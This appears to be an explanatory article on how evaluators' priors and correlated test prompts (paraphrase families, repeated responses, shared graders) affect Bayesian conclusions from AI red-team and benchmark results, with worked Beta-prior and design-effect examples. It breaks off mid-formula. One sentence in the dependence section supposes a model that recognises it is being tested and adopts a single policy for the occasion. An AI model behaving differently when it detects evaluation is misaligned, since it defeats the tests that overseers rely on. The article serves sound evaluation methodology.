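# How evaluators' priors affect updating on AI test results when samples are not independent

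## Priors, test results and independence

Developers test AI systems before release by sending them inputs that might provoke harmful behaviour and counting how often it occurs. Anyone who reads the count, whether a developer, a regulator or an outside auditor, already has some belief about how safe the system is and should update it in light of the count. How much they should update depends on how firmly they held that belief and on how much information the test samples provide, which is usually less than the same number of independent samples would provide.

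Two evaluators might read a red-team report that lists 20 attack prompts and no harmful answers. One was undecided beforehand and now puts the chance that the system is badly protected at 13%. The other was wary beforehand and still puts that chance at 57%. Both did the arithmetic correctly. Is one of them still wrong, and would more prompts bring their estimates closer together?

### How a test result changes a belief

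Some of these tests are benchmarks, which give every model the same prompts and score the answers by a fixed rule. Others are red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system misbehave and can rewrite a prompt after seeing its answer. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), staff at the major laboratories routinely assemble adversarial prompts, score the responses for harmfulness, compare the scores with earlier versions or a threshold, and publish the outcome in safety reports and system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release).

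A failure is a test sample on which the system shows the behaviour under test, such as a harmful answer. The failure rate is the probability of a failure on a sample drawn from a stated population of inputs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions, and an evaluator wants to know the failure rate over that larger population. The rate depends on the model and, as Kaur points out, also on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling plan. For example, a stricter grader will get a higher failure rate from the same answers.

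An evaluator's prior is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible failure rates before she sees the result, and her posterior is what those probabilities become afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed result if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule connects the three, and its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

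posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose both evaluators assume the system is either weak, failing on 10% of attack prompts, or sound, failing on 1%. If the samples are independent, a weak system passes all 20 prompts with probability 0.9^20 = 0.122, and a sound system with probability 0.99^20 = 0.818. The likelihood ratio of weak to sound is therefore 0.122 / 0.818 = 0.149. The undecided evaluator's odds that the system is weak fall from 1 (a probability of 50%) to 0.149 (13%), and the wary evaluator's fall from 9 (90%) to 1.34 (57%).

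The two evaluators applied the same factor to different priors. Ignoring the factor would have been a mistake. Starting from a different prior does not violate Bayes' rule, although that prior may still fit badly with the track record of similar systems.

More prompts help only if the earlier results don't already determine theirs. A second clean result on 20 fresh prompts multiplies the odds that the system is weak by 0.149 again, which takes the undecided evaluator to 2% and the wary one to 17%. After 80 clean prompts, even the wary evaluator is below 1%. Convergence theorems generalise this, under assumptions that matter a good deal. But suppose the second batch is the first 20 prompts with "please" in front, and the system treats the two versions identically. If the first batch was clean, the second is certain to be clean too, whether the system is weak or sound. Its likelihood ratio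 is therefore 1, and the wary evaluator stays at 57% however many such batches she orders.

The strength of the evidence from a clean result also depends on which failure rates are being compared. Kaur calculates this for a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, assuming roughly independent trials. If the rival hypotheses are failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result divides the odds on the higher rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies those odds by 0.77, which is weak evidence. One observed failure can even favour the safer hypothesis. When 1% is compared with 0.5%, a single failure in 520 prompts fits the lower rate better because it is fewer than expected under either rate.

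### Independence and exchangeability

All of these calculations assumed that the samples were independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that, given the failure rate, each sample has the same chance of failure and the result of one gives no information about another. The condition "given the failure rate" is essential. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, note that a Bayesian who held the samples to be independent outright could never learn from them, since past results would not change her prediction for the next one. The undecided evaluator can learn because she does not know the failure rate. Before any testing, she gives the first prompt a 5.5% chance of failure, halfway between 1% and 10%. If it fails, her odds on a weak system rise to 10 to 1 and her estimate for the next prompt rises to 9.2%. The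 samples are dependent under her own probabilities because each result is evidence about the same unknown rate.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti found a condition weaker than independence, called exchangeability, that describes her position without mentioning an unknown rate. A sequence is exchangeable for an evaluator if she judges the same results equally probable in any order. For example, she thinks a failure on only prompt 3 is exactly as probable as a failure on only prompt 17. She need not think that the samples are independent.

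De Finetti's theorem, which he proved in 1929 for sequences of two outcomes, states that an infinite exchangeable sequence of passes and failures behaves as if it were i.i.d. given an unknown failure rate. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (2018) describes such a sequence as a mixture of independent sequences. To find the probability of one particular run of n samples with r failures, the evaluator computes θ^r × (1 − θ)^(n − r) for each possible failure rate θ and averages the results over her prior. As samples accumulate, the share of failures converges to a limit that serves as the failure rate, and her prior is her distribution for that limit. The converse also holds, and *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) describes putting a prior on the unknown distribution of i.i.d. data as logically equivalent to assuming exchangeability.

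De Finetti's theorem requires the exchangeable sequence to be infinite. For example, if a bank has two prompts, exactly one of which breaks the system, and their order is unknown, both orders are equally probable and the pair is exchangeable. Yet no mixture of i.i.d. sequences fits the pair, because any failure rate above zero gives some chance of two failures in a row, which is impossible here. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) confirms that the theorem does not hold for finite sequences in general. Since a test is always finite, the evaluator has to treat it as the start of a sequence that could continue indefinitely, which is close to Miller's use of a super-population.

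### Why families of prompts are not exchangeable

According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti took exchangeability to be a personal judgement about the structure of a learning problem. He thought this judgement presupposes knowledge of the situation, so he did not see exchangeability as a neutral assumption to make when nothing is known. Fortini and Petrone likewise say it expresses the agent's information and is not a physical property of the data. Two evaluators can therefore differ over exchangeability as well as over the failure rate, and an evaluator who learns how the developer built the test may have to abandon the assumption.

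An evaluator might run 20 prompts, of which the first ten paraphrase one request and the last ten paraphrase another. Each set of ten is a family (statisticians say cluster), meaning a group of prompts that tend to fail or pass together. Suppose ten of the 20 prompts fail. The first ten might all fail and the last ten all pass, or failures and passes might alternate. If the evaluator treats the prompts as exchangeable, she must consider these two results equally probable. If she knows about the paraphrases, she will consider the first result more probable, because a request that gets past the system's safeguards in one wording has a fair chance of getting past them in another.

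Real test data partly support her view. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 200 harmful requests into templates, translated them, and filled the blanks in each with several different entities. For the 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Apertus, 2.2% of templates failed with every filling, compared with the 0.02% expected if the fillings were independent. Such templates were still rare, however, and for each model in the study at least 83% of the unsafe answers came from templates that failed with only some fillings. The researchers counted 29.9% of the Apertus templates as broken using all the fillings, but would have counted only 12.3% using one filling per template. Additional prompts from the same family therefore do provide information, though less than the same number of unrelated prompts.

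De Finetti called this middle ground partial exchangeability, meaning that the order of trials does not matter within a type, but the type of each trial does. Suppose someone tosses two coins. If the coins look identical, all the tosses are exchangeable. If they are utterly different, results from one give no information about the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one still give information about the other, but less directly. A version of de Finetti's theorem covers this case by replacing the single unknown rate with one unknown rate per type and a joint prior over all the rates. This describes many AI tests reasonably well, with families in place of coins.

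### How test samples come to depend on one another

Shared wording is only one source of dependence.

- Paraphrases of one template tend to fail or pass together, and they can make up most of a test: the 10,709 culture-specific prompts in *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, derive from only 1,452 underlying harms.
- Several responses to one prompt share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard to refuse, which is why *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as a single unit.
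- Attempts that build on earlier attempts resemble the ones that worked, and this affects fixed benchmarks as well, since Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, observe that authors of adversarial prompts often construct them iteratively around known vulnerabilities.
- One grader often scores every answer, as a single language model did for Neuwinger and colleagues, so a blind spot in the grader distorts all the samples in the same direction.
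- One model state can lie behind every answer: if a model infers that it is under test and adopts a single policy for the occasion, Kaur argues, all the results together carry no more information than that policy does.

An evaluator can use the test log to work out which samples are related through paraphrasing, repeated responses or adaptive attempts. Correcting for these relationships can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, 8,830 responses to the same 350 recurring prompts counted as about 1,716 independent ones after a standard adjustment, the design effect. A faulty grader or a model that recognises the test is harder to correct for, because it affects every sample alike and the log contains no unaffected group for comparison.

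### Two evaluators and 500 prompts

In a larger example, the failure rate can take more than two values. A developer runs 500 prompts, in 50 families of 10 paraphrases each, and observes 25 failures, a rate of 5%. Evaluators A and B both expected a failure rate of 1%, but one was more sure of it than the other.

To write down such a belief, an evaluator needs a probability distribution over failure rates between 0 and 1, usually a Beta distribution. With parameters a and b, it gives each rate θ a density proportional to θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1), and its mean is a / (a + b). Beta(1, 1), which gives every rate the same density, is the prior Llewellyn and colleagues use for each group of similar prompts. As a and b grow in proportion, the mean stays the same and the distribution narrows around it.

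The Beta distribution suits pass-or-fail tests because updating it only takes addition. If the failure rate is θ, the likelihood of r failures in n independent samples is proportional to θ^r × (1 − θ)^(n − r). Multiplying this by the Beta density adds the exponents, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + r, b + n − r) posterior. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies the same rule to each prompt's pass rate. An evaluator with a Beta(a, b) prior behaves as though she had already seen a failures and b passes. The prior strength, a + b, is the number of these imaginary earlier samples.

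| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(10, 990) |
| Expected failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Prior strength | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
| Standard deviation | 0.99 percentage points | 0.31 percentage points |
| Probability of a rate above 2% | about 1 in 7 | about 1 in 200 |

B is ten times as sure as A, meaning that her prior is worth ten times as many samples. For example, B might have seen an earlier version of the system fail 10 times in 1,000 trials, while A had seen one failure in 100. Before the test, both would have given the same single best guess of the failure rate.

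The addition rule uses only the totals, 25 failures and 475 passes, which could come from very different patterns of results. The 25 failures could be spread across 25 families, one in each, so that half of the requests fail under one wording. Or they could fill two families and half of a third, so that 47 of the 50 requests pass under all ten wordings. If A and B apply the rule to the raw totals, each evaluator's posterior is the same in both cases.

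## How prior strength sets the speed of correction

Suppose for now that the 500 prompts are independent, so the totals contain all the information. A's Beta(1, 99) becomes Beta(26, 574), and her best guess of the failure rate rises from 1% to 26/600, or 4.3%. B's Beta(10, 990) becomes Beta(35, 1465), and her best guess rises from 1% to 35/1,500, or 2.3%. Their estimates now differ by two percentage points, even though they started with the same estimate and applied the same rule to the same results.

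### How much weight the data get

With a Beta(a, b) prior of strength s = a + b, r failures in n samples give a posterior mean of (a + r) / (s + n). Rearranging this gives a weighted average of the observed rate and the prior mean:

posterior mean = [n / (n + s)] × observed rate + [s / (n + s)] × prior mean

The data therefore get a weight of n / (n + s). After 500 samples, that is 83% for A (500/600) and 33% for B (500/1,500). Data and prior count equally when n = s, which happens after 100 samples for A and 1,000 for B. A prior ten times as strong needs ten times as many samples for the same correction. If the observed rate stays at 5%, A's estimate comes within half a percentage point of it after 700 samples and B's after 7,000.

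| Samples, 5% of them failures | A's best guess | B's best guess | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.6 |
| 500 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 3.0% | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 4.9% | 4.3% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 4.6% | 0.3 |

The gap grows until about 316 samples, then shrinks. A test of ordinary size can therefore widen the gap between two evaluators who would agree after a much larger one. This happens because A's and B's priors differ in strength. If their priors were equally strong but had different means, the gap would shrink from the first sample, whatever the results were. After n samples, it would be s / (n + s) times its original size. For example, two evaluators with priors of strength 100 and means of 1% and 10% start nine points apart and end 1.5 points apart after 500 samples.

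B's best guess can also make her look more stubborn than she is. Before the test, she put the chance that the failure rate was above 2% at about 1 in 200. Afterwards, she puts it at about 4 in 5. If the decision to release the system depended on whether the rate was above 2%, B would have changed her mind.

Clean results alone, by contrast, won't close the relative gap between A's and B's estimates. After n clean samples the posterior mean is a / (n + s), so 500 clean prompts would leave A at 0.17% and B at 0.67%, and 10,000 would leave them at 0.01% and 0.09%. The difference is then tiny in percentage points, but B's estimate is still nine times A's, and with more clean samples the ratio approaches ten, the ratio of their imaginary failures. This ratio wouldn't matter for a mild failure, but it would for a harm that is serious at one case in 10,000.

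### The odds between two failure rates

The earlier calculation for 20 clean prompts, 0.9^20 / 0.99^20, works in the same way for any number n of independent samples and any two rates, such as an elevated rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Kaur uses this formula to calculate how many clean prompts an evaluator needs to change the odds by a given factor. To divide the odds on the higher rate by ten, she sets the ratio to 0.1 and solves for n. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, n = ln 0.1 / ln(0.99/0.995) = 457.06, which she rounds up to 458. When failures are rare, n is approximately 2.3 / (p_u − p_s), so rates ten times lower require about ten times as many prompts.

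| Rates compared | Odds divided by 2 | Odds divided by 10 | Odds divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from a security company's research lab, so its credibility depends on its algebra. The algebra is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and recomputing the figures in the table gives the same values. The figures are all counts of independent trials, so paraphrases and an adaptive attacker's successive attempts cannot each be counted as a separate trial in n.

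The middle column also shows how many clean prompts it takes to offset a difference in priors. Suppose the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, and one evaluator gives even odds on the higher rate while another gives 10 to 1. The second evaluator needs about 457 clean prompts to reach the first's starting odds, and by then the first is at 1 to 10. Their odds always differ by a factor of ten, but their probabilities eventually converge. They are 50% and 91% at the start, 9% and 50% after 458 clean prompts, and 1% and 9% after 915.

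A strong Beta prior can imply extreme odds between two failure rates. Before the test, B's prior density was about 265 billion times as high at a failure rate of 1% as at 5%, while A's was 57 times as high. The result of 25 failures in 500 is about 925 million times as probable at 5% as at 1%. That is enough to make A strongly favour 5%, but B still favours 1% by about 290 to 1. B may well not have intended such extreme prior odds. They come from her assumption that the 1,000 earlier trials she had seen applied in full to the new system.

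### A clean result against a single failure

As mentioned earlier, a single failure can be evidence for the lower rate if the evaluator expected several. The probability of exactly one failure in n independent samples is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), so the likelihood ratio for one failure is (p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1). When p_u is twice p_s, the failure itself doubles the odds on the higher rate and the n − 1 passes pull them back down. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, Kaur's figures translate into these changes in the odds on the higher rate:

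| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | divided by 13.7 | divided by 6.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | divided by 3.7 | divided by 1.8 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.95 |

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the higher rate is about 0.133%. The clean result is stronger evidence above that rate, and the single failure is stronger below it. At 0.133%, a system would produce about 0.7 failures in 520 prompts on average, so neither outcome would be very surprising. The rate at which the two are equally strong is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, and for 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

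This comparison is between two failure rates, but an evaluator may instead want to know whether the system can produce some output at all, such as working instructions for a weapon. Kaur points out that a reproduced failure is then far more informative. If the procedure would falsely report such a failure with probability 5%, one reproduced case multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by 20. A clean result leaves those odds almost unchanged, since a system with the ability might show it very rarely. Kaur warns against comparing the factor of 20 with the figure for the two failure rates, because they relate to different questions.

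### Where priors come from

The simplest choice is Beta(1, 1), a flat prior with a strength of only 2. Evaluators who use it get the same answer from the same data and have little room to tilt the result. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as a conservative and reproducible starting point for comparing language models, and proves that it ranks them in the same order as their raw average scores. With plenty of data, it agrees closely with methods that use no prior. After 520 prompts with no failures, it gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, which matches Kaur's classical calculation to two decimal places.

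A flat prior poorly describes what anyone believes about rare failures. Its mean failure rate is 50%, and it assigns only a 1% probability to rates below 1%. After 20 clean prompts, the estimated failure rate is still 1/22, or 4.5%. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice for someone who claims to know nothing, gives 2.4% on the same data, so two priors that both look neutral produce estimates that differ by nearly a factor of two.

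Expert judgement can do better if the expert has relevant experience and doesn't have to claim more than she knows. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) covers the assessment of self-driving cars, whose serious failures are also rare. The researchers object to asking an assessor for a complete prior distribution. Based on how similar systems performed, she may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%", but a full Beta curve adds assumptions she never made. When a test shows few failures or none, those assumptions can largely determine the conclusion.

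Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, uses only the partial statement and finds, among all the priors that satisfy it, the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. When a test finds no failures, this prior puts 80% of its probability at exactly 0.1% and the other 20% just above whatever limit the assessor wants to establish. If 500 independent prompts produce no failures, she can be at least 99.7% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1%. For a limit of 0.2%, her guaranteed confidence rises only from 80% to 87%. Zhao and colleagues also warn that informal attempts to be conservative can produce over-optimistic conclusions, because a prior that is cautious about one measure of reliability may not be cautious about another.

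### Using results from an earlier model

Most AI systems replace a version that somebody has already tested, which gives developers another source of priors. Hariri and colleagues simulated this with eight artificial models, each with its own probability of answering each of 30 questions correctly. The models' average accuracies were between 30% and 75%. They "updated" every model by slightly shifting the distribution its probabilities came from and drawing new ones. About 86% of the updates changed the ranking of the eight models, though the old and new rankings remained similar.

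The researchers then estimated the ranking of the updated models from a small number of new trials per question, adding 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 trials per question from the old versions as though they were new. They repeated this 50,000 times for each combination. With few new trials, the old results made the ranking more accurate than a flat prior did. This advantage disappeared as new trials accumulated, and with 16 old trials per question the ranking became less accurate than with a flat prior, because the old results slowed the correction. On each question, the new data get a weight of n / (n + s). The 16 old trials plus the flat prior make s = 18, so even after 16 new trials that weight is only 47%.

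The simulation supports using a modest amount of old data, but Hariri and colleagues leave the question of how much to future work. They also measured only whether the rankings were accurate. If every new version failed twice as often as its predecessor, the ranking might still be correct, but the estimated failure rates would all be wrong.

A later study, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026), used real models, although its prior came from another run of the same model and not from an earlier version. It tested 20 models on four sets of 30 competition mathematics questions. The prior data were one answer per question from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word fragment, while the scored trials used random sampling. With a single scored trial per question, the prior reduced the variance of the rankings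 by 16% to 52%, and on three of the four sets it gave the best agreement with the ranking from 80 trials. It did not help on the hardest set, and with all four sets pooled it did worse than a flat prior, with a rank agreement of 0.79 compared with 0.87 (1 would be perfect). Greedy decoding sometimes ranked different models higher than sampling did, and the prior biased the results towards those models.

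*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* (2026) states that in linear regression, an informative prior beats a flat one if and only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces. In the simplest case, the prior helps at every sample size if its mean is off by no more than about 1.4 of the prior's standard deviations. If the mean is further off, the prior helps up to a certain sample size and hurts beyond it.

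The same comparison applies to failure rates. If the new system's true rate is 2%, A's prior gives a smaller expected squared error than the raw observed rate however many samples she takes, while B's does so only up to about 320 samples. If the true rate is 5%, A's prior stops helping after 73 samples and B's after 31. Neither evaluator knows the true rate when she chooses her prior, so she can't use the rule to pick its strength, but it does show that being too sure adds more error than being slightly wrong.

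### Discounting old results

An evaluator who only partly trusts the old results can give them less weight. Medical statisticians do this with a power prior when they use patient data from an earlier trial. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* defines this prior by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. At 0 the analyst ignores the old data, and at 1 she gives it the same weight as new data.

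For pass-or-fail results, raising the likelihood to a power multiplies the counts by that power. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the resulting posterior, in which the evaluator adds a₀ times the old failures and a₀ times the old passes to her new counts and to whatever weak prior she held before any data. Suppose B's prior comes from an earlier version that failed 10 times in 1,000 trials, and that her prior before those trials was negligible. After the new test, which had 25 failures in 500, her estimate depends on the discount as follows.

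| Power a₀ | Old trials count as | Prior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 samples | none | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 100 samples | Beta(1, 99) | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 500 samples | Beta(5, 495) | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 samples | Beta(10, 990) | 2.3% |

At a₀ = 0.1 she has A's prior. So A and B may have read the same report on the earlier version and disagree only about how far it applies to the new one. That is more useful to argue about than a pair of Beta parameters, because the two evaluators can look at what the developer changed.

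*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons for discounting old data: a very large old data set can overwhelm a smaller, more current one, and the two studies may have differed in their procedures or samples. Both reasons apply to AI tests, where a developer may have retrained the model, changed the grader or written harder prompts since the old trials. Those trials may also have included many paraphrases, in which case they provided less information than 1,000 independent samples would have.

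The method's weakness is the choice of a₀, which *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls the major criticism of it. No formula turns "we retrained the refusal behaviour" into 0.3. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests repeating the analysis with several fixed powers, as in the table above. If the conclusion is the same in every row, the choice doesn't matter. Here the conclusion depends on a₀, so an evaluator who reported only the last row would be hiding the most important judgement in her analysis.

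### Priors that no result can move

No result can change a prior probability of exactly 0, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. A prior probability of 1 is equally fixed. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against using 0 or 1 for anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

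A very small prior differs greatly in practice from a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence can change. If the two possible failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, for example, an evaluator who starts with odds of one in a million on the lower rate can reach even odds after about 2,743 clean prompts.

Few evaluators would deliberately give a possible failure rate zero probability, but it is easy to do so by leaving it out. An evaluator who considers only failure rates of 1% and 10% has ruled out every other rate. If the system fails 30% of the time, she will become certain that the rate is 10%. A Beta prior avoids this problem because it gives some probability to every range of rates. But it gives none to a rate of exactly zero, so no number of clean results can convince an evaluator who uses it that failure is impossible. If she thinks a filter might block some output completely, she has to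 give that case its own probability.

### Noticing that prior and data conflict

B's posterior mean of 2.3% lies between the earlier version's record of 1% and the new result of 5%, and it fits neither. Her estimate looks precise, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.39 percentage points, so she cannot tell from the posterior that something has gone wrong.

An evaluator can calculate how probable her own prior made the result by taking the chance of 25 or more failures in 500 at each possible failure rate and averaging those chances, weighted by her prior. The answer is about 1 in 100 for A and about 1.5 in a million for B. The result was mildly surprising for A, but B's stated beliefs had almost ruled it out.

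One response is to let the data help choose the discount. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes versions of the power prior that give a₀ its own prior, so old results lose weight when they disagree with new ones. If B had given even odds to counting the old trials in full or at a tenth, this test would have moved her to odds of about 2,000 to 1 in favour of a tenth.

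She could also have prepared for the conflict by mixing two priors, with 95% of her probability on Beta(10, 990) and 5% on a flat prior in case the old record turned out to be irrelevant. After 25 failures, the flat part would hold 99% of her probability and her estimate would be 5.2%. If the test had shown five failures, as her main prior predicted, the flat part would have shrunk to less than 0.1% and her estimate would have stayed at 1%. Including the flat prior therefore barely changes her estimate when the old record applies. She has to include it before the test, though, because an evaluator who switches to a weaker prior only after results she dislikes can reach whatever conclusion she wants.

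A conflict can have causes other than a faulty prior. The new prompts may be harder than the old ones, or a new grader may be stricter. The figure of 1.5 in a million also assumes 500 independent samples, but the developer ran 50 families of ten paraphrases. If the ten wordings of a request always passed or failed together, the test would amount to 50 samples with two or three failures. Under B's prior, the probability of two or more failures in 50 is about 1 in 11, and of three or more about 1 in 60. The result would then be somewhat unlucky, and her confidence in the earlier record may be reasonable.

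## Finding and measuring dependence among test samples

The developer's 500 prompts are worth between 50 and 500 independent samples, depending on how strongly the ten wordings of a request tend to pass or fail together. To estimate the number, an evaluator decides what to count as a sample, groups the samples into families, estimates the correlation within families (ρ) and converts it into an effective sample size. She can do this from the test log if it records where each prompt came from and the test produced enough failures.

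### Choosing the unit to count

Testers can calculate a failure rate per response, per prompt, per template or per source document behind several prompts, and the rate means something different in each case. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer 10% of the time. If the tester samples five responses and counts the prompt as a failure when any of them is harmful, the prompt will fail with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

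Kaur analyses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, published in July 2023, which reports four cases among 328 held-out prompts in which the model's response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four prompts in 328 is a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Kaur concludes that readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

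The reported figures give only a range for the rate of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. According to Kaur, the card also mentions that about half the sampled responses were harmful in one of the four cases. If that means two or three out of five, the total was between 5 and 18, or 0.3% to 1.1%. That case also suggests that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated, because a prompt that produces harmful responses about half the time is very different from the 324 that produced none.

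In a preliminary review of nine developer disclosures from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and samples, and none reported with the information a reader would need about dependence. Some disclosures from 2026 specify a unit. For one honesty test of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports about 4,100 simulated sessions, which another AI model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes single-turn and multi-turn results separately, which matters because later answers in a conversation depend on earlier ones.

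To calculate an effective sample size, a reader needs the number of families, such as scenarios, and an estimate of ρ, the correlation within them, as well as a unit and a count. If the 4,100 sessions came from 100 scenarios, for example, a ρ of only 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 820 independent sessions. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) correctly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, but this general warning doesn't provide the figures needed to calculate how much evidence that absence provides.

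### Grouping samples into families

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends grouping samples by the unit of randomisation, meaning whatever the test's author selected independently. In a reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage, that unit is the passage. In the running example, the developer chose 50 requests and then wrote ten wordings of each, so the unit is the request.

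Tests often have several levels of grouping. If the developer had also sampled five responses to each wording, every request would have 50 responses, all in one family. An evaluator who grouped them only by wording would account for the similarity between responses to the same wording but miss the similarity between different wordings of the same request.

When in doubt, it is usually safer to group samples too broadly than too narrowly, because families that are too narrow leave out real correlations and make the result look more precise than it is. Grouping too broadly adds pairs of unrelated samples, but their correlations average out to about zero. It also leaves fewer families to estimate from, which makes the estimate noisier.

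### Deriving the design effect

Each sample scores 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the failure rate is p, each score has variance v = p(1 − p). Two scores from the same family have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρv. Scores from different families have a covariance of zero.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A family of m samples has m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so:

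variance of a family's failures = mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding up the families replaces the m in front with n, the total number of samples. Dividing by n² then turns the variance of the number of failures into the variance of the measured rate:

variance of the measured rate = (v / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent samples would give v / n. The expression in brackets is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. With families of ten and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 prompts give about as much information as 135 independent ones.

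Even a weak correlation matters if the families are large. Kaur calculates that ρ = 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 for families of ten and 3.4 for families of 25. At 3.4, the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal size. As a family grows, its effective size approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which is 3.3 samples when ρ = 0.3. Ten paraphrases already give an effective size of 2.7. Ten more paraphrases of each request would therefore raise the total effective sample size only from 135 to 149, whereas 50 new requests with ten paraphrases each would raise it to 270.

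Miller finds the same limit for repeated responses. In his example, the questions are spread evenly from those a model never answers correctly to those it always does. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. Sampling more can never reduce it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from which questions the test includes, so ρ is 1/3. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as though each came from a separate question.

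The formula assumes families of equal size. If sizes vary, using the mean size for m underestimates the design effect, because large families contain most of the related pairs. Instead, m should be the sum of the squared family sizes divided by n. If the 500 prompts consist of 40 families of five and ten families of 30, the mean size is still ten, but the correct m is 20. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is then 6.7, and the effective sample size is 75 instead of 135.

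### Estimating the correlation from the test log

Suppose results are pass or fail, with an overall failure rate of p. If one sample fails, the probability that another sample from its family also fails is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 5% and ρ = 0.3, that probability is 33.5%, compared with 5% for a sample from a different family.

An evaluator can work backwards from this. For each failure, she finds the share of other samples in its family that also failed, and she averages these shares to get q. If the families are of equal size, her estimate is:

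ρ = (q − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose the 25 failures in the running example fall in 11 families. Four of the families have seven, five, four and two failures, and the other seven have one each. On average, 34% of the other members of a failure's family also failed, which gives ρ = 0.30. The same 25 failures could have followed either of the two patterns described earlier, with very different results.

| Where the 25 failures fall | Share of family members that also failed | ρ | Effective sample size |
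|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 25 families | 0% | treated as 0 | 500 |
| Seven, five, four, two and seven single failures | 34% | 0.30 | about 135 |
| Two whole families and half of a third | 89% | 0.88 | about 56 |

In the first row, the formula gives ρ = −0.05 because the failures are spread more evenly than chance would usually spread them. Treating this value as zero is cautious, since a negative ρ would make the 500 prompts count as more than 500 independent ones.

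### Clustered standard errors

The standard error is the usual measure of how far an observed rate is likely to be from the true one, and about 95% of the time the true rate lies within two standard errors of the observed rate. Miller's paper was an early statement for language models that the usual formula fails when questions come in groups. He recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that doesn't require equal families or a separate estimate of ρ:

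clustered variance = naive variance + (1 / n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

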